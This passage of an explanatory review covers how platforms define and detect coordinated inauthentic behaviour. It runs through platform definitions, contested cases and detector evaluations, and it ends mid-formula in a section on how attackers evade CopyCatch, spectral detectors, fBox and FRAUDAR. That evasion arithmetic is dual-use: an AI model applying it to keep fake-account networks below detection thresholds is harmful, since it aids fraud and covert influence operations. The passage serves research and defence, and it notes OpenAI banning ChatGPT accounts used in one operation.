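Facebook introduced the term coordinated inauthentic behaviour in July 2018, and its head of cybersecurity policy explained it in a video that December (Gleicher, 2018). Other platforms adopted their own terms, and Facebook changed its definition. The table draws on the survey and on *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* (François and douek, 2021).

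| Platform and year | Term | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | coordinated inauthentic behaviour | groups of people or Pages that cooperate "to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing" |
| Facebook, 2019 | coordinated inauthentic behaviour | several accounts, Pages or groups acting together to mislead people or Facebook, with fake accounts "central to the operation" |
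| Facebook, 2021 | coordinated social harm | mainly real users who organise to break the rules repeatedly and cause harm, on the platform or off it |
| Twitter, 2018 | information operation | manipulation that Twitter can reliably attribute to a government or state-linked actor |
| Twitter, 2021 | coordinated harmful activity | groups, movements or campaigns whose coordinated activity causes harm |
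| Google | coordinated influence operation | no precise public definition |
| Reddit, 2022 | content manipulation | spam, vote manipulation and other artificial promotion |
| TikTok, 2023 | covert influence operation | networks that mislead people or TikTok's systems and try to influence public discussion |

The 2019 change made the use of fake accounts a condition for removing an operation. Gleicher explained in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) that most of what manipulation campaigns share is not provably false and would be acceptable from real supporters. Facebook therefore said it would judge campaigns by their behaviour, not by who was behind them or what they said. When it found an operation that used fake accounts, it would remove all the accounts directly involved, including real ones.

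The penalty still depended on who ran the campaign. If a government or foreigners ran it, Facebook would remove everything on the platform connected with the organisers. For spam and other paid amplification without a core of fake accounts, it might only issue a warning or show the posts to fewer people.

The requirement for fake accounts excluded groups of real people who organise to do harm. In September, *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks* (Gleicher, 2021) announced the category of coordinated social harm and its first use, against a network linked to Querdenken, a German movement that opposed COVID-19 restrictions. Its members had used real and duplicate accounts to spread health misinformation, hate speech and incitement to violence. Facebook removed this network but did not ban all Querdenken content. That December, the company, by then renamed Meta (2021), reported removing a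 network in Italy and France for brigading, which means commenting or posting in large numbers to harass or silence people.

For these networks, unlike fake ones, the content of the posts matters. Similar behaviour can help show that the members are organised, but the company also has to establish that they broke its other rules.

### Where the platforms disagree

In June 2020, TikTok users and K-pop fans reserved tickets for Donald Trump's campaign rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma, without intending to go. The legal scholar evelyn douek describes the episode in Slate's *What is coordinated inauthentic behavior on social media?* (2020). Participants deleted their videos after a day or two to conceal the plan, and advised one another on how to get phone numbers to sign up with false details. Facebook's head of security said the stunt would not have met the company's definition of coordinated inauthentic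 behavior, because it involved no fake accounts and misled people off the platform rather than its users.

However, the participants had worked together to mislead others about what they were doing, so the stunt arguably fits the 2018 wording. douek asked how people would have reacted if followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory had done the same to a Joe Biden rally.

Accounts also differ on how much harm the stunt did. Mannocci and colleagues write that the reservations stopped other people from booking. But according to Media Matters' *Stories about TikTok teens taking down Trump ignore simpler explanations*, the campaign accepted unlimited requests and admitted people on a first-come, first-served basis, so false bookings didn't take anyone's seat. The false requests might have led the campaign to expect a larger crowd, although its staff had reportedly allowed for hundreds of thousands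 of them.

The article in Slate also describes 14 large, supposedly independent Facebook Pages that published the same articles from the conservative site the Daily Wire at the same time, with the same text. A network built from shared links would almost certainly have picked them out. Facebook said this was not coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because the accounts were not fake. Later in 2020, an affiliate of Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, paid teenagers in Phoenix to post identical political messages. Indiana University's *Evidence of a coordinated network amplifying inauthentic narratives* reports that Twitter and Facebook suspended some of those accounts, although real people ran them.

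Platforms have also disagreed about a campaign that did use fake accounts. In September 2019, *Cross-Platform Spam Network Targeted Hong Kong Protests* (Nimmo, Eib and Tamora, 2019) described a network that used hijacked and fake accounts on YouTube, Twitter and Facebook to attack the Hong Kong protesters. The network, which became known as Spamouflage, was prolific but had little impact. Google and Twitter treated it as an influence operation. According to Mannocci and colleagues, Reddit recognised that the material on its site was one-sided and of low quality, but didn't consider it a violation of its rules. Each company could examine only the activity on its own service, so some of the disagreement may come from different evidence.

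These differences affect research as well as enforcement. By August 2021, Facebook had disclosed 157 campaigns, Google 65, Twitter 38 and Reddit three, according to François and douek. Twitter's archive was the most detailed, so researchers often use it to train and test detectors. But it included only operations that Twitter could link to a state, and Twitter sometimes got the link wrong. It first attributed 228 accounts to Russia and later to Venezuela. A detector that performs well on these state-linked operations might therefore do worse on a marketing firm or a domestic campaign.

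### Separating coordination, inauthenticity and harm

Mannocci and colleagues sort coordinated groups by authenticity and harm, which can occur in any combination. State-run troll accounts are inauthentic and harmful. Hate groups whose members use their own names are authentic and harmful. Protesters in the Arab Spring who hid their identities to escape surveillance were inauthentic in the narrow sense, but their aims were largely harmless. Fans, mutual support groups and most activists are authentic and harmless. Nizzoli and colleagues point out that inauthenticity doesn't require a group, since one person can run a single fake account to mislead others.

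The methods described so far measure what accounts do, so platforms and researchers need other evidence to establish who runs the accounts and what they want. The surveyed studies judged inauthenticity mainly by bot scores, which miss people paid to post and anonymous dissidents, and wrongly count openly automated accounts as inauthentic. They often judged harm by the share of accounts that a platform had later suspended, which only repeats the platform's own judgement.

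Coordination doesn't guarantee influence, either. Di Marco and colleagues reconstructed how 49,331 tweets about the 2019 UK election spread from user to user, and found that the coordinated accounts had little influence on other users. In simulations on data from state-backed operations, the results varied widely, and some operations had at least as much reach as an equal number of the best-connected accounts in the network.

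### Who was most coordinated in the 2019 election

Nizzoli and colleagues scored coordination in the UK election study without assuming it was dishonest, so their results can be used to test whether strong coordination signals deception. Investigators who started with the highest scores would have reached the tax protesters and pension campaigners before any of the main parties' supporters.

The study also checked which accounts Twitter had suspended. Overall, suspensions had almost no relationship to the strength of coordination, and among the pension campaigners they became markedly rarer as coordination increased. If strong coordination signalled deception, suspensions should have become more common. Nizzoli and colleagues suggest that the pension campaigners may have been a genuine grassroots campaign.

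The shape of the communities was no clearer a sign of deception. The most coordinated pension campaigners formed a cluster of similar accounts linked to one another. The accounts attacking Labour had a few hubs surrounded by many less connected accounts, a pattern the team had also found in earlier work on online manipulation. But ordinary Labour supporters had the same pattern.

The high scores may be partly due to the extra weight that the method gives to rare posts. This weighting helps to expose small botnets, but it also makes a small campaign's supporters look suspicious, because they too share messages that few other people do. Suppose that 5,000 of the 10,782 accounts in the network shared a party leader's post and 40 shared a pension campaigner's post. With the weighting that Nizzoli and colleagues used, the campaigner's post would add about 53 times as much as the leader's to the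 raw similarity of two accounts that shared it.

The study shows that groups with an open cause can have the highest scores, but it can't show how often strong coordination is deceptive, because nobody established who ran the accounts. Nizzoli and colleagues also cite a test by Vargas, Emami and Traynor in which earlier network measures failed to distinguish activists and fan communities from deceptive groups.

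For likes, by contrast, Facebook's investigators found deceit behind all 22 of the CopyCatch clusters they reviewed. The difference is probably due to the kind of action. Few people have an innocent reason to like the same long list of unrelated Pages in the same weeks as dozens of others, whereas every supporter of a party has a reason to repost the same messages during an election. Strong coordination is therefore good evidence of deception only where honest people would have little reason to act alike.

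### The free-expression objection

Protest movements depend on the behaviour that group detectors look for. Protesters share slogans, act at agreed times and, in dangerous places, use false names. Mannocci and colleagues warn that detection tools could be misused to silence particular groups or minorities. A government could do this without a platform's help, since many coordination networks are built from public posts alone. The scores that researchers use to find an operation's most central accounts could also help the police find a movement's organisers.

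Mistakes by well-meaning companies are a more familiar danger. On 31 July 2018, Facebook removed 32 Pages and accounts in its first action under the new label. *The Media Is Giving Facebook a Free Pass to Shut Down Activists*, by Lazare and Tveten, reported that a US anti-fascist coalition said the company had unfairly targeted its event page. The risk increased in 2021, when Facebook extended network-wide removals to groups of mainly real users. SpaceDaily reported that David Agranovich, a Facebook executive, acknowledged at the time that the company had to distinguish people who "organically come together to organize for social change" from networks that cause harm.

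Critics also doubt that companies apply such rules evenly. In the Daily Wire case, The New York Times reported that Facebook was reluctant to act for fear of appearing biased against conservatives, which Facebook disputed. In Slate, douek argues that deciding what counts as coordinated or inauthentic always involves a value judgement, and that companies should not make it alone and largely in private. Platforms answer that publishing detailed rules would help people evade them. She accepts that this may be true but thinks the companies have kept too much secret.

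Developers of these methods generally reply that a detector should give people evidence to weigh, not a verdict. For this reason, Nizzoli and colleagues measure how coordinated each community is, and Mannocci and colleagues recommend combining several indicators, such as automation, the reliability of shared news, and suspensions.

This answers part of the objection. A score makes it harder to treat a borderline group as proven manipulators, and a reviewer who reads the posts will usually recognise a pension campaign. But a graded score still measures only similarity, so it adds no information about who controls the accounts. The platforms hold most of that evidence, such as login addresses. Human review is also slow, and Facebook's staff could inspect only samples of the accounts that SynchroTrap caught.

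Platforms can limit the damage from mistakes by fitting the penalty to the evidence, as Facebook did with SynchroTrap when it cancelled only the matching actions. This works for likes but is harder to apply to a protest, where the matching posts are the speech that needs protection.

Outsiders also need a way to check how reviewers decide hard cases. In October 2020 Facebook published a report on inauthentic behaviour that did not meet Facebook's main definition, including cases where deception and harm were not clear-cut. It presented the report as the first of a series, but a year later François and douek found that no second report had appeared.

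## How well do the methods find real operations?

To test a detector, researchers need ground truth, meaning accounts they know belong to an operation. For influence operations, it comes mostly from platforms. The main source is Twitter's public archive, which opened in October 2018. It grew to more than 141 datasets from 21 countries and includes every tweet the accounts in it had ever posted.

The archive leaves out operations that Twitter never found. The people running them may well have behaved differently from those Twitter caught, so a method that finds 90% of the archived accounts might find a much smaller share of the others. Mannocci and colleagues note that Reddit's few published cases may also be only some of those it found.

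Twitter also kept its detection methods secret. If it found operations by looking for accounts that post the same things at the same time, any method that does the same will score well on the archive. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) gives some evidence that Twitter did not find them this way. Twitter's statements mentioned tips from law enforcement and other companies, and private data such as IP addresses. Twitter also released the Iranian accounts in batches several months apart, although accounts in different batches had posted identical messages at the same time. A search for copied messages would probably have caught them together.

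*Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2020) studied the South Korean secret service's attempt to influence the country's 2012 elections. Investigators took the account names from the agents' laptops, so the list of accounts did not depend on any detector.

### Ten campaigns and four ordinary communities

A test also needs accounts that do not belong to an operation, and the results depend heavily on which ones the researchers choose. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) wanted a harder comparison than random users. In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, they compared ten campaigns from Twitter's archive that were active in 2018 and 2019 with 527 accounts from the US Congress, 568 from the UK Parliament, 818 belonging to security researchers and 543 chosen at random.

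Their program classifies a whole community's activity over a day or a week, without scoring individual accounts. For each day it builds six networks. One connects accounts that repost each other. The other five connect accounts that, within a minute of each other, posted the same text, reposted, or used the same hashtag, mention or URL. Seven numbers describe each network, including its number of accounts and the size of its largest connected group. A random forest learns from the previous 60 days which of these numbers go with campaigns.

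The table gives the results for weekly activity.

| Campaigns in the test | Campaigns : ordinary communities | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already in the training data | 5 : 15 | 0.985 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| Already in the training data | 2 : 18 | 0.980 | 0.971 | 0.969 |
| New to the program | 5 : 15 | 0.602 | 0.877 | 0.709 |
| New to the program | 2 : 18 | 0.283 | 0.715 | 0.397 |

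The researchers reached 15 or 18 ordinary communities by reusing the same four.

The high scores show that the program could recognise further activity by campaigns that Twitter had already identified. Finding new campaigns is more useful, and most of the program's errors on that task were false alarms. The precision and recall figures imply that it flagged at least a fifth of the ordinary activity it classified.

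Vargas and colleagues examined the ten days on which the program most often misclassified an ordinary community as a campaign. On three of them, politicians were responding to public events. Members of Congress were reacting to the State of the Union address and to the president's declaration of a national emergency, both in February 2019, and British MPs were marking Remembrance Sunday. The other seven days had little coordinated activity, and the researchers found no event to explain the errors.

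Reposting was the most informative of the six patterns, mainly because the program learned that large repost networks usually belonged to ordinary communities. This crude rule could easily fail on an unfamiliar community. The link networks were incomplete because many web addresses in the archive were shortened and some no longer worked. The campaigns also had little in common. One Saudi campaign posted identical text for most of 2018, then stopped and relied on shared links and hashtags. Vargas and colleagues concluded that the program needed more work before anyone deployed it.

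### Copied posts in 33 campaigns

Schoch and colleagues study astroturfing, in which an organised campaign poses as independent citizens. They argue that legislators are a poor comparison group because staff often run their accounts and campaigns do not pose as parliaments.

They expected such campaigns to copy and paste because the organisers pay people who may not care about the cause and whose effort is hard to check, so these people do as little as they can. Volunteers in a real movement are more likely to write their own messages and to pick up ideas from friends over hours or days.

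The method links two accounts if they posted the same message within a minute of each other, or if they reposted the same messages within a minute of each other at least ten times. It flags every account with at least one link. Schoch and colleagues applied it to the 33 campaigns, out of 46 in their collection, that had produced at least 50,000 tweets. On average it found 74% of a campaign's accounts.

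To measure false alarms, the researchers built comparison groups for audiences in six countries. One kind of group contained users in the target country who tweeted about as often as the campaign's accounts. The other contained users who had also used the same hashtags as the campaign in the same period. For the Russian campaign aimed at the United States, the method found more than 80% of the operation's accounts and wrongly flagged about 1% of the comparison users. False alarms became much more common only when the time window was far longer than a minute.

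Linking accounts that repost each other worked worst and produced the most false alarms, especially in the Venezuelan comparison groups, since anybody can repost a message they like. The campaigns' working hours were more revealing, though Schoch and colleagues did not use them for detection. The campaigns' accounts were busiest during office hours and quieter on the target country's days off, while ordinary users tweeted more in the evening.

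The false-alarm rate of 1% is probably an underestimate for a search of a whole platform, because the comparison groups were random samples. Suppose a fan club has 500 members among 500,000 people who used a hashtag. A random sample of 1,000 of those people will contain about one member, too few to show that the club's members act together. The data did include all of the campaigns' accounts. Vargas and colleagues chose unusual communities for comparison, but these were intact groups whose members could match one another.

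Schoch and colleagues tested one real movement, a German campaign in which people encouraged others to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Its members matched no more often than the random samples did. This was an easy test because the members mostly posted personal messages, and a campaign that asks supporters to post a prepared text would be a harder one.

### Which shared actions gave accounts away

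*Unmasking the Web of Deceit* compared five co-actions on the same campaigns, which came from six sources in Twitter's archive: China, Cuba, Iran, Russia, Venezuela, and Egypt and the United Arab Emirates together. The comparison shows how much a method's success depends on which co-action it uses.

The table gives the AUC for each co-action, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first two columns show the results of filtering links by strength, first with the cut-offs used in earlier studies and then with those that worked best on this data. The next column shows the results of filtering accounts by their centrality, averaged here from the paper's figures for the six sources. The last column gives the share of an operation's accounts that appeared in the network, from the worst source to the best.

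| Shared action | AUC, earlier cut-offs | AUC, best cut-offs | AUC, centrality | Accounts covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reposting the same accounts within seconds | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 11–71% |
| Reposting the same tweets | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 58–94% |
| Sharing the same links | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 44–94% |
| Using the same hashtags in the same order | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 17–82% |
| Posting similar text | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 32–90% |
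| All five combined | – | – | 0.84 | 84–97% |

With the earlier cut-offs, the methods performed close to chance. Researchers had set those cut-offs high to avoid accusing innocent users, so the methods missed most of the accounts they were meant to find. The best cut-offs worked better, but finding them required the labels.

Rapid reposting was a weak signal however the researchers filtered it. It could not have exposed most accounts in the Chinese, Iranian and Egyptian-Emirati operations, because they never did it. Similar text was useless when the researchers looked for strong links between pairs of accounts, but it worked well when they looked for accounts that resembled many others. Two people discussing the same news often write similar tweets, but it is rarer for one account's tweets to resemble those of hundreds of others.

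Combining the five networks helped mainly by covering more accounts. On average, the combined network's AUC was only 0.02 higher than the AUC for shared links alone. For Egypt and the Emirates, the combined AUC was 0.70, lower than for each co-action on its own except rapid reposting. A classifier trained on labelled accounts from all six sources did better, with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.70.

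The control accounts may have made detection look easier than it is. For each operation, the data included at most about 100 tweets from each control account but the entire history of each operation account. In the Chinese dataset, this comes to about 46 tweets per control account and about 2,700 per operation account. An account with 46 tweets has few chances to match others, so it would end up at the edge of the network even if its owner belonged to a tightly organised group.

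### When operations are rare

All of these tests contain a much larger share of operation accounts than a real platform does, which raises precision:

precision = (recall × p) / (recall × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of accounts that belong to an operation, and f is the false-positive rate, the share of ordinary accounts that the detector flags.

If 1,000 of one million accounts belong to an operation, a detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5% correctly flags 900 of the 1,000. It also flags 0.5% of the other 999,000, or 4,995 ordinary accounts. Its precision is 900 / 5,895, or about 15%, so more than five out of six flagged accounts are ordinary. On a test set that is half operation accounts and half ordinary ones, like those described for the 2017 benchmark, the same detector has a precision of 99%.

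Suppose a search covers one million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to an operation. With the 74% recall and 1% false-positive rate that Schoch and colleagues reported, it would flag 740 operation accounts and 9,990 ordinary ones, a precision of about 7%. A higher proportion of ordinary communities probably also explains much of the fall in precision from 0.60 to 0.28 in the study by Vargas and colleagues, when they made up 18 of the 20 communities instead of 15.

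To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the detector in the example could wrongly flag only 100 of the 999,000 ordinary accounts, or about one in 10,000. A test with a few thousand control accounts can't measure a rate that low.

Requiring large groups, as Facebook did with SynchroTrap, helps remove accounts that match by chance, since these are often scattered. It does not remove organised communities of ordinary users, so precision among the remaining groups depends on how many such communities there are for each deceptive one, and nobody has counted them.

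### The 2024 US election on three platforms

Researchers looking for operations during a live election have no ground truth, so they can't calculate precision or recall. They have to judge each group by reading its posts and profiles. Cinus, Luceri and Minici (2024) did this in *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* for posts about the US election from May and June 2024. They covered 178,379 X accounts, 15,537 Telegram channels, and 6,137 Facebook accounts, Pages and groups.

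They looked for accounts that shared the same links, within or across platforms, and for accounts on the same platform that posted nearly identical text. For shared links, the program gradually raised the minimum strength of a connection between accounts and the minimum centrality of an account. It stopped when even the least dense remaining group suddenly became dense, meaning that most of its members were connected to one another. This avoids a fixed cut-off, but it assumes that dense groups are operations.

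The two searches together flagged 764 accounts on X (0.43%), 233 channels on Telegram (1.5%) and 25 accounts on Facebook (0.41%). The strongest sign of a foreign operation was on Telegram, where the flagged channels, about 1% of those in the data, had posted more than 2,000 messages linking to Russian state-affiliated sites, nearly half of all such links. None of the channels was connected to a media organisation. This fits a covert Russian campaign, but committed readers of Russian media might produce the same pattern, and the study does not establish who ran the channels.

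Other flagged groups look more like ordinary politics. All 16 Facebook accounts with matching text belonged to The Young Turks, a left-leaning news network that was reposting its own material. The search for shared links within X found 19 accounts that mostly shared Fox News articles, and many had similar religious and conservative profile descriptions. Cinus and colleagues call these groups inauthentic, but a publisher that posts the same story on its own Pages misleads nobody, and the 19 accounts could belong to like-minded people. The text search also kept the most central 0.5% of accounts on each platform, so it would flag some accounts even if none were coordinated.

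At most 1.3% of the flagged accounts on any platform turned up in both searches. Cinus and colleagues take this to mean that separate networks use different tactics, but the overlap would be similarly small if one or both searches mostly picked up coincidences.

### TikTok

Most of the methods so far rely on text, links or reposts, and TikTok has relatively little of any of these. Users mostly post videos, and TikTok's algorithm chooses what to show them, largely regardless of whom they follow. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025) tested which co-actions still reveal coordination there. They analysed 793,000 videos about the US election posted by 238,000 users in August and September 2024.

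| Shared action | What the search found |
|---|---|
| Same hashtags in the same order | 68 accounts in each month, posting identical videos |
| Links to the same site in video descriptions | 16 accounts in August and 33 in September, promoting a film about a candidate |
| Posting within the same five minutes | Political accounts, merchandise sellers, stock-market accounts and appeals for donations |
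| Duets and stitches, which build on another user's video | Ordinary users commenting on politicians |
| Video replies to the same people | Committed partisans who did not post in step |
| Similar comments | People reacting to the same news videos |
| Similar speech in videos | Large numbers of users who had reused the same clips |
| Links in comments | A few small groups, mostly sharing other TikTok videos |

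The successful searches found accounts that had much more in common than the action that exposed them. The 68 accounts from August all had usernames beginning with the same presidential candidate's name, and their videos carried the same watermark. They posted one after another, less than five minutes apart. More than a third of their videos had an artificial voice. The September group put political clips on one side of a split screen and unrelated footage, such as chocolate-making, on the other, possibly to hide that the videos were copies. Twenty-one of its accounts had names made up of "user" and a long number.

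The searches that failed did so because copying is normal on TikTok. Users are meant to build on each other's videos, and thousands will post the same clip of a rally. Even with strict settings, the network of similar speech was too dense to separate any group from the rest. Similar text had been a fairly good clue on Twitter when the researchers filtered by centrality, so a co-action that works on one platform may be useless on another.

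Luceri and colleagues judged each group by inspecting it, so they can't say how many operations they missed. For the successful groups, there is strong evidence that a few people ran many accounts, but the evidence of deception varies. Accounts that put a candidate's name in their usernames and "Team" before it in their watermark weren't hiding whom they supported, although they may have been hiding how few people ran them. TikTok had removed only a small fraction of the suspicious accounts. It might have missed the rest or decided that they didn't break its rules.

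### What outsiders can still see

Nearly all of the tests on Twitter date from when researchers could collect tweets cheaply and the company published data on the operations it had removed. X, formerly Twitter, closed its free interface in 2023. Cinus and colleagues had to collect their X data from the website itself, and they collected their Facebook data through CrowdTangle, a tool that no longer exists. The TikTok team used third-party software to collect comments and could not study reposts properly, partly because TikTok's research interface gave little access to them.

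Researchers also have less new ground truth to work with. Renée DiResta describes the change in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*. She worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 analyses of platform takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. On 26 October 2022, the day before Elon Musk took over Twitter, the company gave researchers data on six networks that had targeted the US midterm elections. Cooperation between platforms and researchers collapsed within months, after politicians and commentators described it as censorship. The observatory later closed, which DiResta attributes to political pressure. She is defending her own former work, but the end of the data releases is not in dispute.

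With the 2022 data, outsiders could examine whether anyone engaged with the tweets, which a company doesn't reveal when it announces only how many accounts it removed. The six networks had posted 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333, or 84%, received no likes.

Platforms can also use private data, such as login patterns and device information, to connect accounts that never post the same thing, which methods based on public posts cannot do. Innocent groups are less likely to match on this data, since members of a fan club don't normally share a device. However, DiResta points out that such data might convince a company that a network operates from China without showing who runs it or whether the government directs it. Outside researchers can follow a campaign from one platform to another. DiResta's team found dozens of accounts still active on X that Meta had already identified, including 81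 linked to China.

### X's disclosure of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had found a "bot farm" of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted about American AI and energy policy, claiming that data centres raise electricity prices and strain the grid. Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* quotes the statement at length. X did not explain how it had found the accounts, what connected them, or why it attributed them to China. It said that it suspends accounts that break its rules, but not whether it had suspended these. X did not answer questions from Axios (*China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, 2026).

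The detection method matters here because most opposition to data centres is real. Axios cites a University of Pennsylvania survey from early August in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area. A detector that looked only for accounts making the same complaints at about the same time would mostly find sincere opponents, as the base-rate example suggests. Data on shared devices or network addresses would be much better evidence, and X may have had it. Musk also has a stake, since his AI businesses depend on data centres.

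OpenAI had reported on a similar campaign in more detail in June, in *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026). It banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The users wrote their instructions in simplified Chinese and asked for posts in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. DiResta thinks X may have found part of the same network, and writes that OpenAI traced the operators to a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. OpenAI found no evidence that their posts had spread beyond the operation's own accounts.

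X did not say in its announcement what the other 199,800 accounts were doing, or whether the 200 belonged to a dedicated campaign or were a small part of a spam business. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, looked for the 200 and identified at least 59, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. Those accounts had published 90 posts over a few days in January, and nobody had engaged with any of the posts.

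## What does it cost to evade a group detector?

The case for group detection rests on the assumption that hiding a group weakens it. Evasion can use up accounts, time or labour, or reduce the group's reach. Researchers have calculated these effects for a few detectors, but there is only indirect evidence for most of the others.

### What CopyCatch costs a greedy attacker

Beutel and colleagues considered an attacker who controls N accounts and has promised likes to M Pages. They assumed that CopyCatch finds every forbidden group, meaning any n accounts that like the same m Pages within the time window. In what they call a greedy attack, the attacker takes the Pages one at a time and gives each as many likes as possible without completing a forbidden group.

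All N accounts can like the first m − 1 Pages at once, because no accounts have m Pages in common yet. From then on, only n − 1 accounts can like each new Page. The number of immediate likes is

(m − 1)N + (n − 1)M − (n − 1)(m − 1)

The last term removes likes that the other two both count.

The paper's example settings are 20 accounts, five Pages and a one-week window. Without a detector, an attacker with 1,000 accounts and 100 Pages could give 100,000 likes. Under the rule, the attacker can give 4,000 + 1,900 − 76 = 5,824 likes, with 1,000 going to each of four Pages and 19 to each of the other 96.

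The attacker can add more likes later, but only slowly. The accounts already have four Pages in common, so each of the other 96 Pages can gain at most 19 likes in any week. At that rate, a Page needs about 53 weeks to reach 1,000 likes. Alternatively, the attacker can use a separate set of 1,000 accounts for every four Pages.

| What the attacker does | Accounts | Time | Likes delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
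| Faces no detector | 1,000 | immediate | 100,000 |
| Stops at the limit | 1,000 | immediate | 5,824 |
| Adds likes at the permitted rate | 1,000 | about 53 weeks | 100,000 |
| Uses new accounts for every four Pages | 25,000 | immediate | 100,000 |

Beutel and colleagues point out that this limit is much stricter than any Facebook could put on a single user. A thousand accounts together can add only about three likes a day to each Page, whereas one person could like three Pages a day without being noticed.

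### Why the limit is not a guarantee

The formula applies only to greedy attackers, and a better plan could deliver more likes. Finding the best plan is a version of a problem that Kazimierz Zarankiewicz posed in 1951. He asked how many links a graph with two sides, such as accounts and Pages, can have without containing a complete block of a given size. The problem had no general solution when Beutel and colleagues wrote in 2013. They note that the best general upper limit known at the time, by Füredi, gives no information at realistic sizes. In the example, the limit is more than 300,000 likes, although 1,000 accounts can give only 100,000 likes to 100 Pages.

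Simpler arithmetic gives a better limit for these numbers. If no 20 accounts have liked the same five Pages, at most 19 accounts can have liked all the Pages in any set of five. There are about 75.3 million ways to choose five Pages from 100, so a thousand accounts can complete at most 1.43 billion sets between them, an average of 1.43 million each. An account that likes 46 Pages completes 1.37 million sets, and one that likes 47 completes 1.53 million, so the thousand accounts can give at most about 46,400 likes in total.

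A standard probability argument also shows that some permitted patterns contain about 30,000 likes. The best possible attack in the example therefore delivers between about 30,000 and 46,400 immediate likes, so the rule reduces a well-planned attacker's immediate likes by 54% to 70%, compared with 94% for a greedy attacker.

CopyCatch's near-match setting makes the rule stricter. If liking four of the five Pages is enough to put an account in a group, the same argument guarantees only about 16,000 likes.

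Evasion is harder in practice because Facebook keeps CopyCatch's settings secret, so an attacker has to guess them or lose accounts finding out. But CopyCatch also misses many of the smallest forbidden groups, which makes evasion easier.

### Attacks too small to notice

A detector that flags only groups above a minimum size will miss smaller ones. Shah, Beutel and colleagues (2014) point out in *Spotting Suspicious Link Behavior with fBox* that an attacker who knows CopyCatch's settings can use fewer accounts than the minimum. Facebook could lower the minimum, but CopyCatch would then flag more honest users, and Shah and colleagues argue that a platform would not accept this beyond some point. The number of false alarms a platform will tolerate therefore helps determine how large a group can be without being detected.

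Shah and colleagues calculated how much attackers can do without being caught by another family of detectors, called spectral methods. These methods treat a network as a large table, with a row for each account, a column for each target, and a 1 wherever an account follows or likes a target. A technique called singular value decomposition breaks the table into patterns, ranked by their singular values, which measure their strength. Computing every pattern in a large network would take too long, so the methods they examined generally kept fewer than 100. They miss attacks weaker than the weakest pattern they keep.

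If s accounts all follow the same c customers, the strength of the attack is

strength = √(s × c)

In a Twitter snapshot of 41.7 million accounts, the 50th strongest pattern had a value of about 960. So 960 accounts could all follow the same 960 customers, creating more than 900,000 fake follows, without appearing among the top 50 patterns. The equivalent attack on Amazon would be 140 accounts all reviewing the same 140 products. Products there averaged 12.5 reviews, so 140 more would change how a typical product looked to buyers.

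An attacker with spare accounts can be less conspicuous still. If f accounts share the work so that each customer gets s followers from a different mixture of them, the strength is

strength = s × √(c / f)

The number of accounts an attacker needs to avoid becoming more visible rises with the square of the number of followers each customer gets. Doubling every customer's followers therefore takes four times as many accounts.

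fBox, the detector that Shah and colleagues built to close this gap, examines the accounts that the strongest patterns fail to explain. For each account it compares the actual number of links with the number that the top patterns reproduce. Most ordinary people follow at least some popular accounts, so the patterns reproduce part of what they do. An account in a small, isolated attack has hardly anything reproduced. fBox compares accounts that have the same number of links and flags the lowest few percent.

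Shah and colleagues sampled flagged and unflagged Twitter accounts at several settings, shuffled them, and labelled 1,400 by hand. When fBox flagged the lowest 1% or less, at least 93% of the flagged accounts looked suspicious. But the labels depended partly on whether an account's followers or the users it followed looked suspicious, so they were not fully independent of the network.

A second check used Twitter's suspensions and Google's list of malicious sites, which together marked 6.1% of 65,743 accounts as bad. Of the 1,133 of these accounts that fBox had flagged, 347 (31%) were marked, five times the overall rate. Shah and colleagues conclude that Twitter was missing about 70% of the suspicious accounts fBox found, but some of the unmarked accounts may be false alarms.

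SpokEn, an older spectral method, flagged 8,211 accounts in the same network, and none of them were among the roughly 150,000 that fBox flagged. An operator who shrinks an attack to escape one method can be caught by the other. But fBox flags the lowest 1% at every level of activity whether or not anyone is cheating, so a small language community, or a village whose residents mostly follow each other, could also be flagged.

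### Camouflage and FRAUDAR

A fake account can easily look ordinary by following celebrities as well as customers. In *FRAUDAR*, Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016) designed a detector whose score does not fall when fake accounts add this kind of camouflage.

FRAUDAR looks for a group of accounts and targets with unusually many links between them. In the version that Hooi and colleagues recommend, the score of a group is

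score = total weight of the links inside the group / number of accounts and targets in it

A link to a target with d followers has a weight of 1 / log(d + 5), so following an obscure account counts for more than following a popular one, much as sharing an obscure post does in a coordination network.

Suppose 100 fake accounts all follow the same 100 customers, who have no other followers. The group has 10,000 links with a weight of 0.215 each, and 200 members, so its FRAUDAR score is 10.7. If each fake account then follows 1,000 celebrities, the score stays at 10.7 because the links inside the group haven't changed. If FRAUDAR gave less weight to links from accounts that follow many people, an operator could lower the score this way. FRAUDAR instead bases each link's weight on how many followers the followed account has, and an operator has much less control over how many honest users follow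 a customer.

The search starts with the whole network and removes one member at a time, always choosing the one whose removal leaves the remaining group with the highest score. It then returns the highest-scoring group from any step. Hooi and colleagues proved that this group scores at least half as much as the highest-scoring group in the network.

That proof also limits how much fraud can go unnoticed. If FRAUDAR's best group scores g, no group anywhere can score more than 2g. A block of a fake accounts and b customers can then contain at most this many links:

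2 × (a + b) × g × log(a / λ + 5)

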